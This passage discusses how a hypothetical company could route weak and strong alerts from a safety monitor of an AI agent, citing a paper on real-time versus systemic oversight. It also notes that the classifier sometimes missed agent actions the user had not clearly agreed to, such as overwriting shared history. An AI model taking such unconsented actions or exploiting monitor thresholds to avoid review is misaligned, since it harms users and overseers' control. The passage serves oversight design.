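Weak alerts can go to someone other than the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. In the hypothetical company, software could block the weak cases immediately and send a sample to the developers each week. The reviewer would then see only one level of alert, although the monitor would still use two thresholds. The paper's framework is based on expert discussion, and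 the division of work suggested here would need its own test.

Whether a person should decide a middle case depends on what that person knows. When the classifier missed something in auto mode, the question was often whether the user had really agreed to an action, which the user can answer better than any monitor. A direct question, such as whether to overwrite the shared history, would use that knowledge, but a yellow label would not. If a hired reviewer has seen neither the user's instructions nor the agent's earlier steps, and the screen doesn't show them, the company has little reason to expect the reviewer to judge a weak alert better than the software did.
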